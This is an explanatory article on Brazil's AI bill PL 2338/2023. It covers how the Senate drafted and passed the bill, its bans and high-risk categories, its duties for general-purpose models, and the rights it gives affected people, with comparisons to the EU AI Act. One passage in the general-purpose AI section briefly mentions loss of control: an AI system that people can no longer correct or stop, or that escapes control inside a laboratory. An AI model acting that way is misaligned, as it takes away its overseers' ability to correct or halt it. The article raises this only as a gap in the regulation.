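# Brazil's artificial intelligence bill, PL 2338/2023

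## How the Senate drafted the bill, 2022 to 2024

PL 2338/2023 (PL is short for *projeto de lei*, Portuguese for "bill") is a Brazilian bill that would regulate artificial intelligence according to the risk it poses. It would ban a few uses of AI, put stricter duties on a longer list of others, and give rights to people affected by AI systems, including people who don't use them. A commission of legal experts wrote the first draft in 2022. On 3 May 2023, Rodrigo Pacheco, then president of the Senate, introduced a bill based on that draft (the 2023 text). The Senate passed an amended version (the Senate text) on 10 December 2024.

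The bill is not yet law. The Senate sent it to the Chamber of Deputies, the other house of Congress, on 17 March 2025, and as of November 2026 the Chamber had not voted. Lins (2026), in *Motta adia votação da regulamentação da IA e aguarda acordo com Senado*, reported in June that the Chamber's president, Hugo Motta, had put off the vote, saying that the Chamber was still working on its text and needed to talk to the Senate first. A month later Startupi's *Congresso adia fechamento do Marco Legal e IA habitará no limbo legal* (2026) reported a further delay, until after that year's elections.

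### How a bill moves through Congress

Under article 65 of the Constitution, a bill passed by one house of Congress goes to the other for review. If the second house approves it unchanged, it goes to the president of the Republic for signature or veto. If the second house rejects it, the bill fails. If the second house amends it, the bill returns to the first, which may accept or reject the changes but may not add new ones. PL 2338/2023 started in the Senate, so senators would have the final say in Congress on the deputies' changes. That may be part of why Motta wanted an agreement before a vote.

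Committees do most of the writing. Each has a rapporteur, a legislator who reports on the bill and colleagues' amendments, and proposes new wording. When the changes affect every part of a bill, the rapporteur offers a substitute text (*substitutivo*) that replaces the entire bill.

Many votes are symbolic. The chair asks those in favour to stay as they are, then announces the result. According to the news site Brasil de Fato, symbolic votes are held when there is a deal, and members do not register their votes in the system.

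### Three earlier bills

At the start of 2022 the Senate had several AI bills before it, and Pacheco gave the legal experts three of them to work from. (Another, PL 5691/2019, would have set up a national AI policy, but the Senate did not join it to the rest until August 2023.) PL 21/2020, by the deputy Eduardo Bismarck, was the furthest along because the Chamber had already passed it, and a Senate vote for the same text would have sent it to the president. *Parecer* (Gomes, 2024), the first committee report on PL 2338/2023, summarises the ten articles of PL 21/2020, which define AI, list an objective, foundations and principles, and give guidelines to public authorities. Under that bill, existing agencies with expertise in each sector would write the actual rules.

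The other two bills came from senators. PL 5051/2019, by Styvenson Valentim, had seven articles. Its one firm rule was that AI systems could only assist human decisions and that the person supervising a system was liable for the damage it caused. PL 872/2021, by Veneziano Vital do Rêgo, had six articles of foundations, objectives and guidelines. It had received 17 amendments, including one from Paulo Paim that would have required a study of the effect on jobs before anyone used AI in public or consumer services.

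The three bills have 23 articles in total. In Gomes's summaries, none of the bills has a chapter on the rights of affected people, a list of high-risk uses or any penalties.

The Senate already had a bill from the Chamber ready to vote on, but Pacheco appointed a group to draft a new one. Gomes later wrote that Pacheco wanted to raise the level of the public debate. Two members of the group compared their own draft with the Chamber's bill. In the transcript Senado Federal's *Reunião 01/12/2022* (2022), the rapporteur, Laura Schertel Mendes, called the Chamber's work pioneering and said the new draft tried to go further. Five days later, in Senado Federal's *Reunião 06/12/2022* (2022), Fabrício da Mota Alves argued that the new text had perhaps more legitimacy than the Chamber's because its drafters had listened to so many people.

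Arguments for a short law continued. The Federal Court of Accounts, which audits the federal government, reviewed the AI bills in Congress and warned that excessive or premature regulation could harm innovation. It favoured flexible rules that could keep pace with the technology. Gomes described the warning in a later report, which the Senate reprinted in *Pauta da 17ª Reunião* (Senado Federal, 2024).

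### The jurists' commission

Pacheco created the commission on 17 February 2022 and asked it for a substitute text to replace these three bills. Senado Federal's *Relatório Final* (2022), the commission's report, lists 18 members. Ricardo Villas Bôas Cueva, a judge of the Superior Court of Justice, chaired it, and Mendes, a law professor at the University of Brasília, was rapporteur. Several other members came from data protection. Danilo Doneda had worked on Brazil's general data protection law, Miriam Wimmer was a director of the data protection authority (ANPD), and Bruno Bioni had founded the advocacy group Data Privacy Brasil. Their background probably helps explain why the commission's draft puts individual rights before the rules on risk.

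The commission had 120 days, and got another 120 in July. It held public hearings on 28 and 29 April and 12 and 13 May 2022. The commission's log (Senado Federal, 2022) lists four hearings of three panels each; Gomes's later figure of twelve hearings seems to count the panels. Gomes counts 54 people, who spoke for more than thirty hours. An international seminar on 9 and 10 June added 24 speakers. The commission received 102 written submissions according to Cueva and 103 according to Gomes.

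After the hearings, the commission split into five subgroups, each of which proposed chapters of the draft. The subgroups covered concepts and principles; rights and governance; risk categories and impact assessment; innovation; and supervision. The final report also includes a study of the authorities that regulate AI in 31 member countries of the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich economies.

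These numbers show that the commission heard many people, but they are weaker evidence that the hearings shaped the draft. The jurists do link the two in one place, where they write that many contributors had warned of the dangers of continuous biometric identification in public places and that the draft therefore requires a separate federal law for such systems.

The report ran to more than 900 pages. The members approved it unanimously on 1 December 2022 and delivered it to Pacheco on 6 December. Doneda was too ill to attend the 1 December meeting and died before the report was delivered.

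The draft had a little over forty articles. Mendes described three pillars: rights for affected people, duties that grow with risk, and governance measures for those who supply or operate AI systems. The jurists argued that Brazil could protect rights and develop its economy at the same time, and that clear rules would give companies legal certainty. Juliano Maranhão, one of the members, said they had concentrated on the relations between suppliers, operators, users and the people AI affects. The draft left environmental damage, employment and public investment to other debates and possibly other laws.

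The EU AI Act, the European Union's 2024 regulation, also sorts AI systems by risk. It was still a proposal while the jurists worked, and EU negotiators reached political agreement on it only on 8 December 2023, a year after the jurists had finished.

Sources disagree about how much the jurists took from the European proposal. An article on the Brazilian site RedeGN described their draft as strongly inspired by it. The jurists had already responded to this kind of criticism in their report, which says the draft is not a "legal transplant" and points to its treatment of racism and inequality in Brazil. Mendes and Kira (2023) write in *The road to regulation of artificial intelligence* that the Brazilian bill mirrors the European one in many respects, including a similar list of high-risk uses, but differs in the rights it gives individuals and the means of enforcing them. Their description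 seems fairer, even though Mendes was the draft's rapporteur.

### The temporary committee

Pacheco's 2023 text had 45 articles and, according to Gomes, drew largely on the jurists' draft. The jurists had written their draft as a substitute for older bills, but Pacheco introduced his text as a new bill. Whatever his reasons, this gave senators the last word on it. If the Senate had instead attached the text to PL 21/2020, which began in the Chamber, the deputies would have had the last word.

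On 15 August 2023 the Senate created a temporary committee to examine PL 2338/2023 and all the other AI bills before the Senate. The committee had 13 full members, with Carlos Viana as chair and Marcos Pontes as vice-chair. Viana chose Eduardo Gomes as rapporteur. Gomes had handled the older AI bills, and Mendes had thanked him in 2022 as one of the people who thought up the jurists' commission.

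Hearings ran from 17 October to 1 November 2023. Five of the jurists spoke at the first hearing, and later hearings covered health, elections, cybercrime, industry and the courts. Gomes reported 83 speakers in 14 sessions. The Senate's official log, *Projeto de Lei n° 2338, de 2023* (Senado Federal, 2023), lists ten hearings and about seventy speakers. The last of the ten was the committee's fourteenth meeting, so Gomes may have counted all the committee's meetings rather than only its hearings.

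Pontes then filed an alternative on 28 November 2023 as the first amendment to the bill, though Mendes and Kira date it to December. It had 22 articles, about half as many as the 2023 text. It proposed federal money for training and research, a cybersecurity programme and a national AI council, and would have judged risk by the likelihood and impact of harm.

Mendes and Kira called the Pontes alternative a setback. They objected that it cut the chapters on rights, governance and algorithmic impact assessment (a documented study of a system's effects on rights and of the steps taken to limit harm). Mendes was criticising a rival to her own draft, and the objection about governance looks slightly too strong. According to Gomes's summary, the Pontes text had a chapter on the duties of developers and operators at each level of risk, and another on liability. The objection about rights holds up,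 because the 2023 text has a chapter of rights for affected people, while Pontes had a single article of principles on protecting the human species and personal data. Gomes never adopted the alternative as a whole, but he recommended accepting part of it in every version he wrote.

The first of those versions in the Senate's log is the report of 7 June 2024. Gomes revised it repeatedly over the next six months, each time with a fresh recommendation on his colleagues' amendments. The lists in the log and in his June reports give these totals:

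| Version | Amendments filed | Accepted in full | Accepted in part |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 June 2024 | 6 | 1 | 3 |
| 18 June | 55 | 16 | 13 |
| 4 July | 129 | 21 | 20 |
| 28 November | 149 | 26 | 29 |
| 3 December | 198 | 26 | 58 |
| 5 December | 198 | 27 | 58 |

(Gomes submitted two lists on 28 November; the table uses the one he read out in committee. One amendment, number 183, appears in both columns of the last two versions.)

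Most of the activity came at the very end of the drafting. In the five days after 28 November, senators filed 49 more amendments, and the number that Gomes accepted in part doubled. Accepting an amendment "in part" can mean taking a single phrase from it, so the totals are a poor measure of how much the bill's substance changed.

Gomes consistently supported Vanderlan Cardoso's proposal to require identifying marks on AI-generated content. He also supported, from the time it was filed, Alessandro Vieira's proposal to make public participation in impact assessments the rule. Gomes's own draft had called for participation "whenever possible". Viana chaired the committee but failed to remove the regulator's power to update the lists of risky uses. Gomes did not support another of Vieira's amendments, which explicitly extended the duties on general-purpose models to generative AI, until 3 December.

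The committee kept putting off its vote. It cancelled a meeting on 12 June. On 18 June Fabiano Contarato and Weverton asked for more time to study the report, and the committee agreed to hold the further hearings Pontes had requested. On 9 July Marcos Rogério moved to postpone the debate and the vote, and the committee again postponed the bill. Gomes did not produce another version until the end of November.

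The new hearings took place on 1, 2 and 3 July and on 4 September. Most speakers at the first, on risk categories, came from business groups and technology companies. Reporters Without Borders, the digital rights coalition Coalizão Direitos na Rede and a trade union confederation were represented on 2 July. On 3 July the singers Marisa Monte and Roberto Frejat appeared alongside representatives of Google and the banks. The September hearing, on self-regulation, had five speakers, including two from policy organisations in Washington and one from Brazil's National Confederation of Industry.

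In his report of 18 June, Gomes wrote that the jurists and the committee had received thousands of technical contributions. He acknowledged criticism that the Senate did not publish them on a digital platform, as it would in a public consultation. He replied that elected legislators receive such contributions, analyse them and decide, and that this does not diminish democracy, but he accepted that the Senate could improve its rules on transparency and participation. His reply is a reasonable defence of the Senate's authority to decide, but outsiders still have no easy way to trace a change in the text to the person who asked for it.

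### The votes of December 2024

The committee planned to vote on 3 December, postponed the meeting once more, and approved Gomes's report on 5 December by symbolic vote. Brasil de Fato attributed the result to a deal between government and opposition. The two sides had been at odds over provisions that would have required AI systems to respect the integrity of information and to combat disinformation, and Gomes took out some passages to secure the agreement. (Industry and the large platforms had been pressing for changes too.)

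Data Privacy Brasil's *The artificial intelligence legislation in Brazil* described the committee's approval as unanimous and praised the text for still protecting fundamental rights. One of the jurists founded the group, so this praise is not fully independent, but it suggests that people close to the original draft found the late changes acceptable.

The full Senate agreed on the same day to treat the bill as urgent, and took it up on 10 December. By then, senators had filed another 45 amendments. Esperidião Amin withdrew 14 of his, and Gomes recommended rejecting all the others. The leaders of three parties, including President Lula's Workers' Party and the right-wing Liberal Party, had each asked for a separate vote on an amendment, but these requests were no longer pending when the Senate voted on the bill.

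The Senate then approved the substitute text in a symbolic vote, with one change to the wording of article 44. Senators Cleitinho, Eduardo Girão, Hamilton Mourão and Magno Malta had their opposition recorded. Senate procedure gives a substitute text a second, supplementary round, but nobody offered amendments and the text became final without another vote. The Senate archived PL 21/2020, the bill that the Chamber had passed, along with six other bills.

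Because the vote was symbolic, there is no tally. It would be a mistake to report the result as 77 to 4, because some of the Senate's 81 members may have been absent and others may have disliked the bill without saying so. The vote is decent evidence that the party leaders had settled their differences, since none of them insisted on a separate vote. It is much weaker evidence of how many senators wanted the law, and almost no evidence of what they thought about its individual provisions, because the three requests for separate votes on a few of those provisions never reached a vote.

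## How the bill sorts AI systems by risk

The Senate text sorts AI mainly by what people use it for. It bans uses classed as excessive risk, imposes stricter duties on those classed as high risk, and places few obligations on the rest. The same software can therefore be high-risk in a hospital and almost unregulated at home. A separate, short set of rules covers general-purpose AI, meaning models that can serve many tasks, such as large language models.

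### What the bill covers

Article 4 defines an AI system as a machine-based system that infers from its inputs how to produce predictions, content, recommendations, decisions or other results that can influence its surroundings. The definition is broad and close to the one in the EU AI Act. Senator Rogério Carvalho wanted to limit it to models too complex for anyone to analyse. Gomes rejected this in *Complementação de Voto*, the late November 2024 version of his report, because it could narrow the law too much.

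Article 1 excludes:

- AI that a person uses for purely private, non-economic ends;
- AI for national defence and nothing else;
- research, testing and development before a system reaches the market or enters service (though tests under real conditions must comply with the bill);
- services that only store or carry data for AI systems.

The 2023 text, available in English in the AI policy database AGORA as *Brazil Federal Senate Bill of Law No. 2338, of 2023* (2023), had no such list of exclusions, although its definition of an operator left out people using AI for personal, non-professional purposes. The EU AI Act's exclusions are similar to those in the Senate text, but it also exempts systems used only for national security.

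### Excessive risk

Article 13 prohibits the development, deployment and use of AI:

- to induce people to behave in ways that harm health, safety or other fundamental rights, their own or anyone else's;
- to exploit people's vulnerabilities so as to induce such behaviour;
- to judge from people's personality, characteristics or past behaviour how likely they are to commit crimes or other offences;
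- to enable or facilitate the making or spreading of child sexual abuse material;
- by public authorities, to give people a universal score that illegitimately or disproportionately governs their access to goods, services and public policies;
- in autonomous weapons, which the bill defines as systems that can select and attack targets without further human intervention once someone has activated them;
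- to identify people remotely and in real time by their biometric features in publicly accessible spaces.

The last ban has four exceptions. The first covers criminal investigations and prosecutions, but only if a judge has given prior authorisation, there is reasonable evidence against the suspect, the proof cannot be obtained any other way, and the offence is not minor. The second covers searches for victims and missing people, and grave, imminent threats to life or physical safety. The third applies when police catch someone committing a crime that carries more than two years in prison, provided they tell a judge immediately. The fourth covers recapturing fugitives and enforcing arrest warrants and other court orders.

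The exception for warrants is the widest. Some people will always have outstanding warrants, so police could use this exception to justify running facial recognition almost continuously. However, Article 13 requires such use to be proportionate and strictly necessary, and an official must review the system's match. The stricter 2023 text allowed continuous biometric identification for public security only under a separate federal law, with a court's authorisation, and in three kinds of case that did not include warrants.

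Coalizão Direitos na Rede's *Pílulas de Conhecimento sobre IA* (2025) argues that the exceptions would legalise much of what police already do, and that they leave the status of these systems unclear because the bill gives them no risk level. The first complaint is fair, but the second is only partly fair, since article 23 requires public bodies to assess the impact of biometric identification before using it.

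The coalition's point about intent is stronger, because the first four bans apply to systems that have the prohibited purpose. A company could argue that an image generator falls outside the ban because nobody built it to produce abuse material. Gomes's November draft banned any system that made such material possible, whatever the developer's intention, but the Senate text moved that ban back under the purpose clause. Developers must still take measures against prohibited uses of their systems, which partly closes the gap.

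The ban on autonomous weapons is also limited, because article 1 excludes AI for national defence. The ban would mainly apply to police forces, private security and anyone selling such weapons for other purposes, and would probably not stop the Brazilian army from developing one.

Most of these bans have European counterparts, with some differences in scope. The EU's ban on social scoring extends to private companies, and its ban on crime prediction covers only predictions based solely on profiling or personality. The EU also prohibits indiscriminate scraping of facial images to build recognition databases, the use of biometric data to infer traits such as religion or sexual orientation, and most emotion recognition at work and in schools. The Brazilian bill does not specifically ban any of these, though it treats emotion recognition as high-risk. The EU restricts live facial recognition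 only for law enforcement, while the Brazilian ban applies to everyone, including shops and stadiums. But EU police may use it to look for suspects only for listed serious crimes with maximum sentences of at least four years.

### High risk

Article 14 lists twelve areas of use. Several count only under certain conditions.

| Item | Use | Condition or exception |
|---|---|---|
| I | Safety devices in critical infrastructure, such as traffic, water and electricity | Significant risk to people's safety and of illicit or abusive interruption of services; the system must be decisive |
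| II | Admitting students, judging their progress or monitoring them | Must be a determining factor in admissions; monitoring purely for security is exempt |
| III | Hiring, promotion, dismissal and evaluation of workers | None |
| IV | Access to essential public and private services, including welfare | None |
| V | Priorities for emergency calls and other essential public services | None |
| VI | Helping judicial authorities to establish facts and apply the law | Risk to individual freedoms and the democratic rule of law; administrative tasks are exempt |
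| VII | Autonomous vehicles in public spaces | Significant risk to physical safety |
| VIII | Assisting medical diagnoses and procedures | Significant risk to physical and mental integrity |
| IX | Police analysis of large data sets for behavioural patterns and profiles | None |
| X | Administrative authorities' use of AI to weigh evidence or predict offences from profiles | None |
| XI | Biometric emotion recognition | Confirming a specific person's identity is exempt |
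| XII | Deciding who may enter the country | None |

Under a literal reading of the infrastructure condition, a controller that accidentally cuts off a city's water might not count as high-risk, because the interruption would be neither illicit nor abusive. Item X allows authorities to predict offences from profiles, which is hard to reconcile with the ban on predicting crime from people's characteristics. The coalition would move such prediction to the prohibited list.

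A use in one of these areas is not high-risk if the AI is an intermediate technology that neither influences nor determines the outcome, or if it performs a narrow procedural task. The EU has a similar exemption that also covers systems that prepare or improve human work. Unlike the Brazilian bill, EU law excludes systems that profile people from the exemption and requires providers that rely on it to document why.

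The EU's high-risk list covers eight areas, including most of the Brazilian ones. It also includes credit scoring, life and health insurance, and systems meant to influence elections. Medical AI is covered by a separate rule, which treats AI as high-risk when it is a safety component of certain regulated products, or is itself such a product, and the product needs an outside conformity check.

Makers and users of AI systems in neither category must still keep them secure and respect the basic rights of affected people (article 17), put an identifier in synthetic content (article 19) and report serious incidents (article 42).

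### Who decides the category

Companies initially classify their own systems. Before putting a system into use, they can carry out a preliminary assessment under article 12, which is a simplified self-assessment of the system's risk. Regulators can count this optional assessment in a company's favour when setting penalties. The 2023 text would have required it for every system.

In a November 2024 report, Gomes changed preliminary assessment from a legal duty to a good practice, and his reasons are hard to reconcile. In the same report, he refused to delete the rules on preliminary assessment because he considered the procedure important for sorting systems by risk. He presented the change as partial acceptance of an amendment by Mara Gabrilli, but by his own summary, she had asked on this point only for a quicker way to accept analyses by foreign authorities.

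If a company skips the assessment, its system stays in the same risk category, but regulators have no record of the company's reasoning. Coalizão Direitos na Rede wants to make the assessment mandatory again, while letting regulators simplify or waive it for small firms. That seems a sensible compromise, because without some record regulators would have to find misclassified systems largely through complaints and their own enquiries.

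Regulators would make the final decision on how a system is classified. The bill would create the National System for AI Regulation and Governance (SIA), a network in which the ANPD would coordinate the authorities for sectors such as health and banking. These authorities could demand a preliminary assessment, and the ANPD could reclassify a system after hearing from the company.

Article 15 also lets the SIA add new high-risk uses. It must weigh the likelihood and severity of harm and rely on at least one of ten criteria:

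- unlawful or abusive legal effects that also worsen access to public or essential services;
- high potential for material or moral damage, or for discrimination;
- significant effects on a vulnerable group;
- how far the damage can be reversed;
- a record of past damage;
- a degree of opacity that seriously hinders supervision;
- potential for systemic damage, for example to cybersecurity, and violence against vulnerable groups;
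- the extent and likelihood of the risks, set against mitigation and expected benefits;
- significant risks to health;
- harm to children's development or integrity.

The 2023 text also included large-scale deployment as a criterion. Gomes removed it, arguing that most AI systems train on large amounts of data, so the criterion would have burdened too many of them. This reasoning looks mistaken, because the criterion concerned how many people a system affected, the area it covered, and how long and how often it ran, none of which depends on the size of the training data.

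Before changing the high-risk list, regulators must allow public participation, analyse the likely effects of the new rule and hear the affected industries. They must also provide a transition period. Sectoral authorities can specify which uses within the twelve areas do not count as high-risk. The bill does not expressly limit additions to those areas, whereas the European Commission can add uses to the EU list only within its eight existing areas. The 2023 text also let the regulator extend the prohibited list, but article 15 of the Senate text mentions only high risk, so new prohibitions would probably need a new law.

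### Duties for high-risk systems

Article 18 divides the extra duties between developers and deployers. Developers must record the governance measures they took, test the system for safety, provide logging tools and supply enough information for others to interpret its results. Deployers must document the system's life cycle, its reliability and safety tests, and the degree of human supervision behind its results. They must also check those results for accuracy and discrimination. Both developers and deployers must act against discriminatory bias where the use creates that risk. Distributors must verify that a system complies before it goes on the market.

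Companies need only make "reasonable efforts" to meet these duties, in line with the state of the art, and sectoral authorities may relax or waive some obligations. The 2023 text gave more detail on data quality and required an inclusive design team.

High-risk systems also need an algorithmic impact assessment (articles 25 to 28). In order, the developer or deployer must:

1. start before the system goes on the market, and consider the specific context in which people will use it;
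2. obtain the necessary information from other companies in the supply chain, which it may request subject to trade secrets;
3. record the risks and benefits to fundamental rights, the measures to reduce harm and how well those measures work;
4. share the assessment with the sectoral authority (this duty falls on the developer);
5. publish the conclusions, again subject to trade secrets;
6. update the assessment periodically, and at least whenever the system changes significantly.

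Anyone in the supply chain who later discovers an unexpected and relevant risk must tell the authority and the other companies immediately. Regulators decide when the public must take part.

Data Privacy Brasil notes that companies may design their own methods as long as they cover this minimum. The 2023 text was stricter. It prescribed four stages (preparation, identifying risks, mitigation and monitoring) and required assessors to be functionally independent and to consider even speculative evidence where harm might be irreversible.

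Public bodies must stop using a high-risk system if they cannot eliminate or substantially reduce the risks identified in the assessment. No equivalent rule applies to private companies, so a company could document a serious remaining risk and still launch the system unless a regulator intervened. The EU requires only some deployers to assess effects on fundamental rights, chiefly public bodies, private providers of public services, and users of credit-scoring and certain insurance systems. But EU providers of high-risk systems must run a continuous risk-management process and complete a conformity assessment before selling them.

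### An example: screening job applicants

Suppose a supermarket chain buys software that reads CVs and ranks applicants. The software infers a recommendation from data, so it is an AI system, and the chain's use is commercial, so no exclusion applies. It isn't prohibited, provided it does not also predict which applicants are likely to steal. (The ban on predicting offences from personality or past behaviour is not limited to the police.)

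Software that screens and ranks job applicants is high-risk because item III of article 14 lists applicant screening. It stays high-risk even if a manager makes the final choice, because the ranking influences the outcome. If the software only scheduled interviews, the exemption for narrow procedural tasks would probably apply.

The vendor is the developer and the supermarket chain is the deployer. The vendor tests the software, builds in logging, takes measures against bias and explains how to interpret the rankings. The chain keeps its own documentation, records how much its managers supervise the rankings and checks whether the results disadvantage groups such as older applicants. If the chain substantially modified the software, it would take on the developer's duties too.

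The developer or the deployer must also complete the impact assessment before launch. Article 25 assigns this duty according to their role, so they could disagree about who is responsible. No single agency regulates recruitment, so the ANPD would probably supervise under article 47, which gives it that role wherever no sectoral regulator exists. A rejected applicant could ask for an explanation and a human review.

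Under the 2023 text, the software would also have been high-risk, but the vendor would first have had to do a preliminary assessment. EU law also classifies it as high-risk, and the exemption in that law would not apply because the software profiles people. An ordinary private employer in the EU would not need to do a fundamental-rights assessment.

### Two harder cases

The 2023 text listed credit scoring as high-risk, but the Senate text does not. A bank's scoring model might still fall under item IV if credit counts as an "essential" private service, a term the bill does not define. That reading is harder to defend because senators removed the explicit entry. Regulators could put credit scoring back under article 15, and the coalition wants Congress to do so because of evidence that such systems discriminate. EU law explicitly treats credit scoring as high-risk, except for systems used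 to detect fraud.

A general chatbot that gives medical advice is harder to classify. If a hospital sets one up to help doctors diagnose patients, item VIII applies wherever there is a significant risk to health. The hospital is then a deployer, and becomes a developer if it has changed the system's purpose. But if someone at home asks the same chatbot about a rash, the bill excludes that use because it is private.

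In its preliminary assessment, the company that sells the chatbot must consider the uses it can reasonably expect, which certainly include medical questions. It is unclear whether that makes the chatbot itself high-risk, and it may depend on how the company presents the chatbot.

The 2023 text would have covered more of these cases because it listed health applications without requiring them to pose a significant risk. Under EU law, classification depends on the provider's intended purpose, so a chatbot sold for diagnosis would usually be a high-risk medical device, while a general assistant normally would not.

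### General-purpose AI and systemic risk

Article 29 requires developers of general-purpose and generative AI to carry out the preliminary assessment and to check for systemic risk as part of it. Article 4 defines systemic risk as potential harm from such systems that has a significant impact on individual and social fundamental rights.

If there is systemic risk, article 30 requires the developer to meet several duties before offering the system commercially. The developer must describe the model, document its tests and any risks it could not remove, and use only lawfully collected data. It must also publish a summary of the training data, reduce energy use and write usable technical instructions. These duties also apply to open-source models. The SIA can simplify or waive the duties.

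The duties do not directly address dangerous capabilities, such as help with biological weapons, or loss of control, meaning an AI system that people can no longer correct or stop. A regulator could cover some of these risks, because a model that helped to kill people would affect the right to life, and developers must document tests for "reasonably foreseeable risks". But the bill does not require specific tests for such capabilities or protection against theft of the model, and it does not forbid release when the remaining risk is too high. Because the rules exclude pre-market development, they would largely not apply to a system that escaped control inside a laboratory.

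According to Data Privacy Brasil, an earlier draft would have required developers of generative AI to take measures to identify, analyse and mitigate foreseeable risks before release, and Gomes removed that duty in December 2024. The remaining duties mostly involve documenting risk, which can still be useful if the regulator reads the documents.

The EU instead starts from capability, presuming that a model has systemic risk if training used more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (basic arithmetic steps). The Commission can also designate other models. The EU's definition of systemic risk covers public health, safety and security as well as fundamental rights. Providers of these models must test them adversarially, reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and secure the models. The EU's code of practice, a voluntary guide to meeting these duties, lists biological and other mass-casualty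 weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control among the risks to assess. Brazil's bill has no computing threshold, which avoids tying the law to a number that will become outdated, but leaves each developer to make the initial judgment of whether its own model is risky enough to trigger the duties.

### Timetables

If the bill becomes law, its prohibitions and general-purpose AI rules would apply 180 days after publication, and most duties for high-risk systems would apply after 730 days (article 80).

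The EU planned to apply its duties for listed high-risk uses from August 2026 and those for AI in regulated products from August 2027. The Commission proposed a delay in November 2025, and in May 2026 negotiators for the European Parliament and the member states agreed on new dates of 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and 2 August 2028 for AI in products. The deal changes the dates more than the list of high-risk uses, and it adds a ban on AI that produces child abuse material or sexual images of people without their consent.

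Brazil would still be later. Even if the president signed the bill in January 2027, its high-risk duties would not apply until 2029.

### Will the list age well?

The main objection to this design is that a fixed list becomes outdated and covers harmless uses. IAB, a Brazilian lawyers' institute, warned against legislating on something lawmakers do not yet understand and against blocking innovation with excessive regulation. ITS Rio, a technology policy institute, applied the bill to 110 Brazilian AI projects and found that 35% could count as high-risk, compared with 18% in a European study of the EU rules.

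That gap is suggestive, but the two studies looked at different markets, so some of it may reflect the mix of projects rather than the law. A high share also doesn't prove overreach. If many Brazilian projects are in health or hiring, a law aimed at those areas should cover many of them.

Supporters reply that regulators can revise the list. Coalizão Direitos na Rede says that this lets the law keep up as the technology changes, and that sectoral agencies keep the leading role in their own markets. A technical note published by CGI.br, Brazil's internet steering committee, defends the broader design because it places heavier obligations on riskier systems. Gomes similarly defended his November draft as more flexible than the European approach, which he called precautionary and static.

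The reply is fairly convincing against the criticism that the bill's risk categories will become outdated, and the power to list uses that are not high-risk partly answers the criticism that the bill overreaches. The reply is weaker on the prohibitions, which regulators apparently cannot extend, and on online content, because Article 77 leaves the use of AI to moderate and recommend content to a separate law. The Senate had already removed social media recommendation systems from the high-risk list.

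It also depends on regulators' power to designate new high-risk uses, without which the objection would be largely right. Brasil de Fato described a push by opponents to remove that power, and Data Privacy Brasil reported pressure to weaken article 15, possibly with the federal government's support.

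## Rights of affected people, liability and enforcement

Companies would owe their duties on risk mainly to regulators, who may never hear about a particular wrong decision. The bill therefore also gives rights to the people an AI system affects. Pacheco's justification for the 2023 text, in AGORA's translation, calls this a model "based on rights". Affected people can make claims directly against whoever runs a system, and Article 11 lets them go to the relevant agency or to court, individually or collectively.

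### Two levels of rights

Articles 5 and 6 divide the rights into two groups. The first group applies to every AI system the bill covers, and the second only to high-risk systems. An applicant whom the supermarket chain rejects because of its high-risk ranking software would have the rights in both groups.

| Right | Systems | What the rejected applicant could get |
|---|---|---|
| To know that AI is in use | All | Free, easily understood notice that software is ranking the applications |
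| Privacy and data protection | All | Access to the personal data the chain holds, and correction of errors |
| Non-discrimination | All | Correction of unlawful bias, for example against women who have taken maternity leave |
| Explanation | High-risk | The main reasons for the low ranking, such as a two-year gap in employment |
| To contest the result | High-risk | A chance to argue that the software misread a date, and a review of the ranking |
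| Human review | High-risk | A recruiter who reconsiders the application |

The last two rights overlap, but only human review requires a person to look at the decision. The chain might answer a challenge by correcting the date and running the software again. Neither right guarantees the applicant the job, since the recruiter may reach the same conclusion.

The right to non-discrimination also covers indirect discrimination, where a seemingly neutral criterion unlawfully or abusively disadvantages a group. A single applicant would struggle to detect this because it shows up only across many applications, so collective claims are probably more useful than individual ones.

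CGI.br points out that other laws already provide the rights that apply to every system. Brazil's data protection law also lets people request a review of decisions made solely by automated processing, but it does not require a human reviewer. The bill's main addition is therefore the second group of rights, which also applies to systems that only advise a human decision-maker.

### Limits on the rights

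A company may leave trade and industrial secrets out of an explanation, but the rest must be sufficient and intelligible. The vendor of the ranking software could probably keep its formula secret, but the chain could not reply only that the applicant had scored badly. The chain must provide the explanation free of charge and within a "reasonable" time. Regulators would set the deadlines, with simpler procedures for small firms.

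The rights also depend on the "state of the art", which means roughly what is technically feasible. Article 8 separately requires human supervision of high-risk systems, but waives it where the company can show that supervision is impossible or would take disproportionate effort, in which case the company must use effective alternatives. Coalizão Direitos na Rede objects that a system nobody can supervise should not be on the market. This objection is strong where supervision is impossible, but weaker where it would only take disproportionate effort, because an alternative safeguard might protect people just as well.

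The coalition would also extend the high-risk rights to anyone who can show that a system has harmed or endangered them, whatever its category. This would help people when a company has wrongly classified its own system as low-risk. In *Contribuições à Comissão Especial de Inteligência Artificial da Câmara dos Deputados* (2025), Data Privacy Brasil proposes adding a right to refuse the use of one's personal data to train AI. It argues that the right to object in current law has worked badly, citing X, LinkedIn and Meta, which began using customers' data for training by default.

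### What the Senate removed

The 2023 text gave people broader rights. Before using any AI system, they were entitled to know what it was for, who operated it, what part humans played and which kinds of personal data it used. Anyone affected could request an explanation, which was due within fifteen days, extendable once. People could contest a decision and ask for human intervention whenever the decision had relevant legal effects or a significant impact on them.

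The Senate text instead bases the stronger rights on the system's category. Gomes dropped the "relevant legal effects" test in November 2024 to tie these rights to risk and make the law more predictable. Companies gain some certainty, but people lose protection when a system outside the high-risk list makes a serious decision about them. One example is credit scoring, which the Senate removed from that list.

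Gomes also removed a general right to human determination, reasoning that the rights to explanation, contestation and review already covered it for high-risk systems. Those rights do not fully replace it, because the 2023 text required a human to make the final decision where the effects might be irreversible or endanger someone's life, and a later review may come too late in such cases.

The Senate text gives individuals more rights than the EU AI Act does. The EU Act lets people ask a deployer to explain the AI's role in a decision and the decision's main elements if the decision significantly affects them. This right covers most of the listed high-risk uses. Anyone may also complain to a regulator, but the Act gives no general right to contest a decision or have a human review it. EU data protection law gives both rights, though mainly for solely automated decisions. If a manager in the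 EU rejects a job applicant after reading the software's ranking, the applicant might therefore get an explanation but have no right to a review.

### Who pays for harm

Under ordinary fault rules, a victim must prove the damage, its cause and the defendant's fault. Strict liability removes the need to prove fault. Under presumed fault, liability still depends on fault, but the defendant must disprove it. A court can also shift the burden of proof on other points, including causation.

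The 2023 text made companies strictly liable for damage caused by high-risk and excessive-risk systems, each to the extent of its part in the damage, and presumed fault for all other systems. Companies could escape liability by proving that they had not supplied, used or profited from the system, or that the damage was caused entirely by the victim, a third party or an event beyond anyone's control.

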